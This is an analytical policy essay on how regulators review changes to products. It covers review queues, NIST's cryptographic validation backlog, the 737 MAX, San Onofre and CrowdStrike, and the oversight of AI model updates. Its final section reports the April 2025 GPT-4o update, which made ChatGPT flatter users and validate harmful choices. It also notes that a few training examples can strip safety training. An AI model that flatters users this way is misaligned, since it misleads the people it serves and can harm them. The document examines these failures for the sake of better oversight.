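FedRAMP dropped most of its permission requests because they had become a bottleneck. Many other regulators still review changes before release, and their queues can grow long even when reviewers can handle the average workload.

### A worked queue

In this invented example, a central reviewer can finish 10 changes a month on average, or about one every three days. Changes arrive at random, some take longer to review than others, and the reviewer takes them in order of arrival. Under the standard model of such a queue (Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times), the average time from submission to decision is

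W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here W is the time in months, μ is the number of changes the reviewer can finish in a month, and λ is the number that arrive.

If eight changes arrive each month, a change takes half a month on average, with three days of review and 12 of waiting. If 9.5 arrive, the average rises to two months, even though the reviewer is idle 5 percent of the time. The wait is long because changes sometimes arrive in clusters, and the reviewer cannot use a quiet week to work ahead. If 20 arrive, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by about 10 a month and reaches about 120 after a year.

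If local reviewers take 60 percent of those 20 changes, the central reviewer receives eight a month and the average falls back to half a month, provided that the local reviewers can handle the other 12. This depends heavily on how changes are classified. If local reviewers take only 55 percent, the central reviewer receives nine a month and the average doubles to a month. At 50 percent, the queue grows without limit. If an accident made everyone slightly more cautious about classifying changes, the central reviewer could fall behind within months.

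### Adding mistakes

Twenty changes a month is 240 a year. Suppose that 1 percent of them, or 2.4 a year, are dangerous. They should all go to the central reviewer, but 20 percent go to a local reviewer by mistake. Local review catches half of the dangerous changes it sees, and central review catches 90 percent. The expected number of dangerous changes missed each year is:

- by local review: 2.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24
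- by central review: 2.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.19

The total is about 0.43 misses a year, or one every 28 months. Misrouted changes make up a fifth of the dangerous changes but more than half of the misses. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | Dangerous changes missed per year |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.43 |
| Half as many changes are dangerous | 0.22 |
| 10 percent are misrouted instead of 20 | 0.34 |
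| Local review catches 60 percent instead of 50 | 0.38 |
| Central review catches 80 percent instead of 90 | 0.62 |

The central catch rate matters most, point for point, of the three numbers a regulator controls, because most of the dangerous changes go to central review. If it falls by 10 points, the local catch rate has to rise by 40 to compensate. So an overloaded regulator takes a large risk if it tells its specialists to hurry.

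With the same numbers, a central reviewer that examined every change and caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones would miss only 0.24 a year. But it would have to work more than twice as fast to keep up, and if the extra speed reduced its catch rate below 82 percent, it would miss more dangerous changes than the staged scheme does.

### Cryptographic modules

The U.S. and Canadian governments have had a queue of this kind for years in their Cryptographic Module Validation Program. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and protects the keys, such as a software library or a chip. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module against a standard called FIPS 140-3. The laboratory sends its report to a central reviewer run jointly by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to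 NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, two reviewers examine the report and exchange comments with the laboratory until they have no more questions.

A maker must go through this queue to sell encryption to the U.S. government. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected. The laboratories do most of the testing, which reduces the central reviewers' work on each module. But the laboratories cannot issue certificates, so just as many modules still reach the reviewers.

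By early 2024 the wait for validation was about two years. Corsec, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through the process, gives average government waiting times in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. They rose from 647 days in October to 728 the following May, apparently in 2023–24. Only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard when Corsec wrote.

Later records show two modules that spent most of the process waiting for a reviewer. The sec-certs project, which tracks security certificates, follows an Amazon module through at least 377 days in 2025 and 2026 in *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*. The module waited 329 days (87 percent) for a reviewer. The first review then took 25 days, and the laboratory and the central reviewers took another 23 to settle the comments. An Intel module, in sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*, waited 250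 of its 341 days (73 percent). Two modules are too few for a reliable average, but in both cases starting the review earlier would have saved much more time than reading the report faster.

The queue has since become shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* shows it falling from 226 modules on 3 August 2026 to 196 on 22 August, and NIST listed 183 on 23 November. NIST named 174 of these and gave their status:

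| Who had to act | Modules | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Central reviewers | 105 | 71 under review, 22 with replies to check, 12 waiting for review |
| Laboratories | 65 | 50 answering reviewers' comments, 15 correcting reports after a first quick check |
| Both, or the billing office | 4 | 2 in final checks, 2 awaiting payment |

More than a third of the modules were with laboratories, so hiring more central reviewers would not have sped them up. Only 12 were waiting for a review to start. Eight of these had begun waiting within the previous month, but four, all SK hynix solid-state drives, had been waiting since 2025. Some other modules had been under review since July or August. Reviewers may now be opening reports sooner without finishing them much sooner.

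The progress of a module from the company SafeLogic suggests that the improvement is real. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the module entered the queue on 19 May 2026. NIST's list shows that by 18 November the central reviewers had commented on it and had the laboratory's reply to check. The Amazon module had waited almost 11 months before anyone began to review it.

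### The 2024 shortcut

Part of the improvement came from reviewing less. In June 2024 NIST began issuing interim validations for modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. The laboratories had fully tested these modules, but the central reviewers checked the reports only for completeness, as NIST's *Caveats* explains. Because of this lighter review, an interim certificate lasted two years instead of five. To get the other three years, the maker had to send a follow-up report for the central reviewers to examine.

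Makers could refuse the offer and wait for a full review, but NIST would start that review only after it finished the interim requests and the reviews it had already begun. According to Corsec, NIST also planned to spend less time answering questions from laboratories while it cleared the backlog.

atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), from a testing laboratory, describes the certificates as having "reduced assurance". The size of the reduction depends on how often central reviewers find a real security flaw that the laboratory missed, as opposed to an error in the paperwork. The follow-up reports offer a good way to find out, because they come from modules that agencies are already using. If the reviewers find serious flaws in many of them, the shortcut was a mistake.

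Interim validation was a reasonable response to a two-year queue, since agencies would otherwise have kept using older modules. But it postponed some of the work. The first interim certificates reached their two-year limit in mid-2026, and every maker that wants to keep one must submit a new report to the central reviewers. atsec reports that NIST planned to return to normal reviews in January 2025, at first completing about 24 a month. At that rate, the 183 modules listed in November 2026 would take seven to eight months to review.

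### Lighter routes for modified modules

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out twelve routes, eleven of them for modules that already have a certificate. These are the ones that matter most for software updates:

| Change | What the laboratory does | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| New contact details or corrected grammar | No testing | Separate, faster |
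| Bug fix that does not affect security | Confirms this and tests the affected requirements | Separate, faster |
| Support for another operating system | Runs the full set of regression tests | Separate, faster |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Tests the affected requirements and runs some regression tests | Separate, faster |
| Less than 30 percent of security features changed | Tests the affected requirements and runs the full set of regression tests | Main queue |
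| More extensive change | Tests the module as if it were new | Main queue |

The laboratory applies the 30 percent threshold separately to several kinds of feature, including algorithms, security services and self-tests. If a module has ten approved security services and the maker changes two, 20 percent have changed. The maker then saves some testing, but the module joins the same first-come, first-served queue as new modules. The central reviewers can also reject the calculation and ask for a full submission.

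The rule is easy to apply, but it measures how much has changed rather than how dangerous the change is. A small error in the random-number generator could make every key guessable, while a maker could redesign several minor services without weakening anything. The FAA rejects counts of changed lines for much the same reason. NIST's version is less risky than it looks because central reviewers still examine changes below 30 percent.

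### What the wait does to security patches

Certified products often need security fixes after their evaluation. *sec-certs* (2023), a study by the project behind the queue records, examined products certified under Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme. It found that 59 percent of their known vulnerabilities became public after the certification date.

When a maker patches a cryptographic module, the certificate does not cover the new version until a laboratory has tested it and NIST has accepted the result. A government agency can install the patch immediately and run an unvalidated module, or wait and keep a module with a publicly known weakness. When NIST accepts the patched version, it normally removes the old one from the certificate.

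The vulnerability route shortens this period. The maker doesn't have to meet most of the guidance published since the original submission, and the laboratory runs fewer tests than it would for a new module. But the route allows few changes other than the fix. A maker that normally combines fixes with new features has to prepare a separate version for validation, which takes time and leaves it with two versions to maintain.

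A new release can also get stuck before it reaches the main queue. The developers of the programming language Go shipped version 1.26.0 of its cryptographic module with the language. Geomys, which manages the validation, reported that the tests were complete but that it could not submit the module without a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness. Users could already select the new module, but it was not even on NIST's list yet.

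Makers of other security products have similar complaints. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), a survey about Common Criteria, 61 percent of participants agreed that evaluation takes too long relative to the product's life. Evaluations took six months to a year on average. One participant, from a telecommunications equipment company, pointed out that cloud software may have a new release every month. At that rate, customers could be six to twelve versions past the evaluated one by the time the company receives its certificate.

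### Do more local reviewers help?

The EU gives local reviewers more power than NIST does. Its notified bodies issue most medical device certificates themselves, so applications usually don't have to wait in a central queue afterward, but the notified bodies still became a bottleneck.

New EU rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021. They required stronger evidence for many devices and set stricter standards for the notified bodies, which all had to apply for a new designation. Only 36 had been designated by the start of 2023. According to the European Commission, makers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. An application commonly took 13 to 18 months. About 17,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

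The EU avoided a shortage of devices by extending the deadline. In March 2023 it gave makers of the riskiest devices until the end of 2027 to complete the move to the new rules, and most others until the end of 2028. By 2025 there were about 50 notified bodies, but waits of more than a year were still common. Makers caused some of the delay because they often sent incomplete applications. Similarly, many of NIST's modules are waiting for a laboratory to answer questions.

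Adding notified bodies can help only if it adds qualified assessors. If a new body recruits its assessors from an existing one, the total capacity stays the same. The EU could have approved bodies faster by accepting less experienced staff, but in the worked example that would lower the local catch rate.

The FDA has the opposite arrangement, in which private companies do the review but the agency makes the decision. Since the late 1990s, makers of some low- and moderate-risk devices have been able to send a 510(k) to an accredited private company instead of the FDA. The company reviews it and sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA aims to decide within 30 days. The maker pays the company instead of paying an FDA fee. Makers have used this option for only a small minority of 510(k)s.

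One weakness of the programme was that FDA staff often repeated the private reviewers' work, which gave makers little reason to pay for it. The practice was common enough that the FDA promised to eliminate "routine re-review" in its 2017 agreement with the device industry on user fees.

Repeating even a small share of local reviews centrally can cancel the benefit of local review. In the worked example, local reviewers take 12 changes a month and leave eight for the central reviewer. If the central reviewer also repeats one in eight of the local reviews in full, its load rises to 9.5 reviews a month, and the average time a change spends there rises from half a month to two months. If it repeats one in six, its load reaches 10 reviews a month and it never catches up.

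The FDA had reason to check the private reviews, since it remained responsible for the decision and some of the reviews were poor. But a reviewer adds no capacity if the FDA has to repeat all of their work, so it is better to find out which reviewers do poor work and train or remove them.

### What the remedies cost

Fees can pay for more reviewers and discourage careless submissions. NIST's *Archived Notices* lists the charges from October 2018 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. The lightest changes had no basic fee, a module with modest security changes cost $4,000, and a new one cost $8,000 or $10,000. NIST charged up to $4,000 more if a report took extra time because it was complex or badly prepared. But a fee for each submission encourages makers to save up fixes and submit them together, which leaves users with known faults for longer. atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate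 Maintenance* explains that NIST waived its fee for vulnerability patches under FIPS 140-2 to encourage makers to submit them.

Automation can shorten a crowded queue by much more than it speeds up each review. With 9.5 changes arriving a month, raising the central reviewer's capacity from 10 a month to 12 would cut the average turnaround from two months to 12 days. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that laboratories submit their evidence in a structured, machine-readable form. Automated checking suits encryption especially well because a computer can run an algorithm and compare its output with the known right answer. Most questions about a medical device or an AI model have no such answer, but automated checks could still find missing documents and failed tests, which would leave reviewers more time for judgement.

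Another option is to let local approvals take effect and have the central reviewer examine a random sample of them. In the worked example, a 10 percent sample would add 1.2 reviews a month and raise the average time from half a month to one and a quarter. It would take about 46 years, on average, to catch one dangerous change that local review had missed, so sampling is a poor way to catch rare dangers. It is much better at measuring common errors, such as changes put in the wrong risk class. Local reviewers may also take more care if they know that someone could check their work.

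Time limits on submitters keep stalled submissions from staying in the queue indefinitely. NIST puts a module on hold if the laboratory has not answered comments within 90 days, and normally drops it after 180. It may also drop a module that has not finished within two years of the start of review, though it considers whether the laboratory caused the delay. A time limit on the regulator is harder to design, because someone has to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. If the change is approved automatically, a surge of submissions could put unreviewed changes into use. Refunding the fee is safer, but it does little for a maker waiting to release a fix.

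A regulator can also give more freedom to makers or local reviewers with good records, as EASA does, but those records contain little evidence about rare dangers. Local reviewers in the worked example see about one dangerous change every two years between them, so an individual reviewer could have a clean record after a decade simply because they never met one. The regulator could learn more by planting known faults in practice submissions and counting how many each reviewer finds. This would take some of the specialists' time, but it would measure the catch rates that the worked example assumes.

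## How has sorting changes by risk gone wrong?

Sorting changes by risk fails when a dangerous change gets a light review because someone misjudged what it could do. This happened with the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX, the steam generators at the San Onofre nuclear plant, and a security update from CrowdStrike. Each time, the company that wanted the change also classified it. The San Onofre change was to hardware, but U.S. nuclear plants use the same sorting rule for software.

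### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and in some conditions they make the nose rise too easily. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 as a modified version of a design from 1967. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

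In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing assessed the safety of MCAS on the 737 MAX before making the system much more powerful. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traces the system's development. Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. A stabilizer has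 less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

Boeing's engineers still considered high speed the critical case, so they did not update the safety assessment. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, and the panel found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C.

The larger movement also made slow responses by pilots more dangerous. Boeing assumed pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. But in a Boeing simulator, one test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, long enough for MCAS to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure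 found that Boeing did not share this result with the FAA, though no rule required it to. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and JATR found no studies that supported it.

The analysis missed the danger of a single bad sensor partly because the rules for modified aircraft only required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so they were outside the review, even though they could affect MCAS. The panel recommended that makers also examine "areas affecting a change".

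Boeing had also analysed only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives wrong readings. That combination was already rated catastrophic without MCAS, so adding MCAS could not raise its rating, and Boeing did not update the analysis. But MCAS had made wrong readings from a single sensor far more dangerous, and that fault is much more likely than the combination.

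The FAA had little chance to notice. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated them to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, and the Boeing organisation that acted on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. The hazard analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

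Extending MCAS to low speeds should have triggered escalation, but escalation depended on Boeing recognising the change as important. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version. A simpler rule would have worked better here, requiring Boeing to send the FAA any change that lets software move the flight controls farther or in new conditions. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, although the critical change is easier to spot after two crashes.

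Boeing had to change the software before the MAX could return to service. The first two safety issues in the FAA's (2021) review are MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time they indicate the nose is too high.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that restricts what the FAA may delegate and requires makers of large airliners to tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots. This requirement would have covered MCAS whatever Boeing called it. The FAA must also approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and the manufacturer's managers may not interfere with those employees' work.

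Some of the law took years to put into practice. The FAA took until April 2024 to finish its rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards. The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern system for alerting the crew after the end of 2022. Two unfinished versions of the MAX would have missed that deadline, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the alerts across the MAX fleet.

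### San Onofre

Southern California Edison began replacing the four steam generators at San Onofre's two reactors in 2009. Each contained thousands of thin tubes carrying hot, radioactive water from the reactor, and heat passed through the tube walls to make steam. The new generators did the same job as the old ones but had 377 more tubes each and different supports. Edison asked the NRC to approve some related changes to the plant's licence, but it installed the generators themselves under 10 CFR 50.59, without a licence amendment for the whole design.

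In January 2012, a steam generator tube at San Onofre leaked a small amount of radioactive material. Inspectors then found unusual damage to hundreds of tubes, KPBS reports. According to the NRC, the generators in one reactor had run for the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power, and those in the other for about one year. The NRC later blamed the damage on vibration caused by the design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

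Edison had classified the change using incorrect calculations. The generators' manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, used a computer model that greatly underestimated how fast steam would flow around the tubes, so it did not predict the vibration that made the design dangerous. A plant's safety analysis already covers a ruptured tube, so a new tube design would need approval under that part of the rule only if it raised the likelihood of a rupture more than minimally. The same underestimate would have hidden such an increase, making approval seem unnecessary.

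A trigger based on the physical design would not have depended on that calculation. For example, the NRC could require approval whenever a licensee changes the number, arrangement or support of the steam generator's tubes, since the tube walls keep radioactive water out of the steam system. This would send some harmless replacements to the NRC, but plants replace steam generators so rarely that the extra work would be small.

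After the leak, an NRC inspection concluded that Edison had reviewed the design changes appropriately under 50.59, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. But in October 2014, the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* that NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 and failed to recognise its shortcomings. The inspector assigned to the steam generators was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. The team's leader told the inquiry that the NRC had no specific training for 50.59 and that its regional offices interpreted the inspection procedures differently.

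A former NRC official told the Inspector General that the agency might have found the flaw if it had required a licence amendment, according to Utility Dive. NRC reviewers would still have had to question the steam model. NRC staff included the Inspector General's concerns in their own review of the case, which proposed 17 actions on various subjects, partly to ensure that plants comply with 50.59, according to an NRC blog post (2015).

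### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company updated it in two ways. It tested new program code extensively and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It gave lighter checks to "Rapid Response Content", which defines the suspicious behaviour the existing code looks for, and then sent this content to all customers at once.

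On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one of these content updates as part of its regular operations, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the machines crashed at every restart, so they could not download the correction and someone had to repair them by hand. By 29 July about 99 percent of the sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

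The cause was a mismatch between two parts of the software. In February CrowdStrike had added a new type of content for detecting attacks that abuse the way Windows programs communicate. This content could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). The first updates of this type, in March and April, accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never read it.

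The July update was the first that required the program to check the 21st item on a list for a particular value. The list had only 20 items, so the program read memory beyond its end, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tool for checking content before release had approved the update because the tool was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 items.

No regulator was involved. CrowdStrike classified the update as content because of its file type, and was confident in it mainly because earlier content of this type had worked. But none of those releases had used the 21st item, so in effect the July update ran a part of the program that had never run on customers' computers. If CrowdStrike had required a fuller test whenever content used a feature for the first time, the update would probably have crashed a test machine instead of customers' computers.

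CrowdStrike had a good reason for a fast route, because customers are exposed to a new attack until the sensor can recognise it. It kept that route but added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, corrected the tool that approves content, and began to release content in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and the release process. Most of this account comes from CrowdStrike, though its *Tech Analysis* reports that outside researchers have also analysed the bug.

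### Small changes that add up

A series of changes can also become dangerous when each one is in the right class. Suppose a car needs 50 metres to stop from a certain speed, and a regulator reviews only updates that lengthen this distance by 10 percent or more. The maker releases an update every month to make braking smoother, and each one adds 4 percent. None needs a review, but after a year the car needs 80 metres. The total increase is 60 percent, because each update adds 4 percent to a distance that has already grown:

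1.04¹² ≈ 1.60

The regulator can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it fully reviewed. The first two updates would bring the distance to 54.1 metres, about 8 percent above that version's distance. The third would bring it to 56.2 metres, 12.5 percent above, and would need a full review.

However, the baseline moves each time the regulator approves a new version. If it approved every third update, the car would still need 80 metres after a year, despite four reviews. A cap on the total change since the original certificate would set a firmer limit. With a cap of 20 percent, the maker would have to apply for a new certificate before releasing the fifth update, which would bring the distance to 60.8 metres.

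The effects of many combinations of changes can't be added up into a single number. One update might make the car follow other vehicles more closely, and another might make its collision alarm quieter. Neither changes the stopping distance, but together they give the driver less time to react and a weaker warning. To find such combinations, the regulator needs to review the whole product periodically, for example once a year, even if no single update has crossed a threshold. A harmful combination could still be in use for months before the next review, so these reviews work best alongside the other two limits.

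Accumulated changes were part of the problem with the 737 MAX, the twelfth modified version of the 1967 aircraft. JATR found that the FAA's rules for modified aircraft worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features. Its guidance on when a modified aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or to the pilots' role.

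Medical AI could have the same problem. Crabtree and colleagues point out it is unclear how predetermined change control plans would stop a series of permitted updates from adding up to a substantial modification. The maker writes a plan's impact assessment before any retraining, so the assessment is only a prediction. The maker can test it by comparing each version with the original device, but only for the results the plan measures.

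### Why changes end up in the wrong class

A common mistake is to classify a change by its type instead of its possible effect. CrowdStrike's update was "content", Edison was replacing old equipment, and Boeing was adjusting a function it had used before. Such labels are quick to apply and usually right, since most content updates and replacement parts are harmless, but reviewers who rely on them can miss the rare change that is dangerous. It is safer to ask what would happen if the change went wrong, as the U.S. Air Force does, and to use the type of change only when the answer is obvious.

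Sorting changes by risk is useful only if the hazard analysis is current. Boeing could have applied a strict rule to MCAS and still reached the wrong answer, because its analysis described a weaker version of the system. One remedy is to link each hazard analysis to a specific software version, so that a new version cannot go forward until someone has confirmed or revised the analysis. This keeps people from forgetting the check, though they can still do it carelessly.

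Makers also have reasons to prefer the class with lighter review. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an email about a 2013 Boeing meeting. Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Airlines wanted to move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed them.

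The incentive to choose the lighter class can be strong. Suppose a full review takes 11 months longer than a local one, and each month of delay costs the maker $2 million. Choosing the lighter class then saves $22 million. If auditors find one wrong classification in 20, the fine would have to be $440 million to cancel the expected gain. If the regulator cut the extra wait to two months, the saving would fall to $4 million and a fine of $80 million would be enough. Shorter queues therefore make it easier to get makers to classify honestly, and they also bring fixes to users sooner.

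Few engineers make this calculation deliberately, but when a case is unclear, an engineer facing a deadline may find the arguments for the lighter class more convincing. JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and recommended that manufacturers have safety staff independent of the designers. Such staff could also classify changes, since they would have less to gain from a quick approval.

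### The case for delegation

Even after the MAX, the panel found that letting manufacturers review many of their own changes does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided that the regulator stays involved and supervises the work properly. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work because manufacturers employ many more specialists than the authorities do.

The safety record gives this view some support. When the panel reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. Delegation was common throughout that time, so it is compatible with very safe flying. But the record does not show whether flying would have been safer with less delegation. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43 percent of the FAA staff who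 responded believed that the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry.

The MAX itself provides better evidence for delegation. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. This local reviewer saw the danger, but the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes. Boeing's procedures required such employees to try to resolve problems internally before involving the FAA's experts.

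Central review also has weaknesses. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing. At San Onofre, federal inspectors examined the evaluation and missed its shortcomings. Moving every decision to the central reviewer would not have solved these problems and would have lengthened the review queue.

Delegation is easier to defend if local reviewers can escalate a concern without risking their careers. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had made retaliation against these reviewers less likely but still possible, for instance through decisions about pay.

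The FAA has since returned a different task to Boeing in a way that could provide better evidence. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. These certificates cover newly built aircraft, not design changes, but the FAA can compare the defects that each side finds in similar aircraft. If Boeing's staff consistently found fewer, the FAA would have a reason to investigate before giving them more work.

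## Does the size of an AI model update predict its risk?

A small update to an AI model can change its behavior a lot. In experiments, as few as ten training examples have removed much of a model's safety training. In April 2025, an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. A developer can measure an update's size before release, and a regulator can check the measurement, but treating an update as minor because the developer changed very little could lead to a mistake similar to CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike gave its faulty update a light check because it was "content" instead of new code.

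### What can change in an AI system

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. The developer first trains the model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge (pretraining), and then trains it further to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests (post-training). Once the model is in use, the developer can also change how it behaves without training it again.

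| What changes | Example | Does a version number reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | A larger model trained from scratch | Usually, because the model gets a new name |
| Later training | More training to make answers friendlier | Sometimes |
| System instructions, which the model reads before the user's message | An instruction not to flatter people | Rarely |
| Tools and memory | Web search, or notes from earlier conversations | Rarely |
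| Safety filters | A second model that blocks answers about weapons | Rarely |
| Computation per answer | Longer reasoning before each answer | Sometimes, if the developer offers it as a separate setting |
| Access | A phone app, or permission for customers to retrain the model | No |

A model can keep the same name even after large changes to its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name.

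Companies that build products on a model can often choose a dated version, which gives them a firmer baseline. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with some results improving and others getting worse. But a dated version keeps only the model fixed, and the developer may still change the filters and tools around it.

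### The changelog study

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, has tried to estimate how many updates matter. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises its study of 143 changelogs, the public notes in which developers describe their updates. The changelogs came from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI and covered October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

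They judged that 61.1 percent of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features or bringing a model to more users. Only 4.8 percent focused on safety or security. The updates also raised accuracy over the initial releases, by an average of 10.2 percent on graduate-level questions and 32.3 percent on mathematical reasoning.

The study proposes that the level of review should depend on the type of update:

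- Comprehensive risk assessment: updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring the model to a new platform. Examples are longer outputs from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and an iPhone app for Gemini.
- Simplified assessment or none: minor performance improvements and updates to developers' tools.
- Encouragement: updates that improve safety.

If 61.1 percent of 143 updates had needed a comprehensive assessment, each developer would have had to do about one a month. That seems feasible for a large company, but a single central reviewer would have received five or six a month from these developers alone.

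The 61.1 percent figure is a judgement about what updates could do, so it is weak evidence of how many actually increased risk. It also can't be a share of exactly 143 updates, because 87 would be 60.8 percent and 88 would be 61.5 percent. The researchers may have counted individual changes within the changelogs. Other researchers might classify the same notes differently, and changelogs contain only what developers choose to publish.

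The tiers depend on the same descriptions. The study's main example of why updates need oversight is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That update was described as an improvement to the chatbot's personality, which sounds like a minor performance improvement, so a reviewer who relied on the description could have exempted it. The study acknowledges that it is hard to define and measure these changes so that significant ones don't escape review.

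### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective", according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of what happened. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. CNN reported that when one user said they had stopped taking their medication, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you."

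The update combined several changes, including ones that made more use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. During this stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

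A modest change in rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 30 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, a small trial similar to the first step of a staged rollout. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

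Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone and style. These impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it also relied on users' approval.

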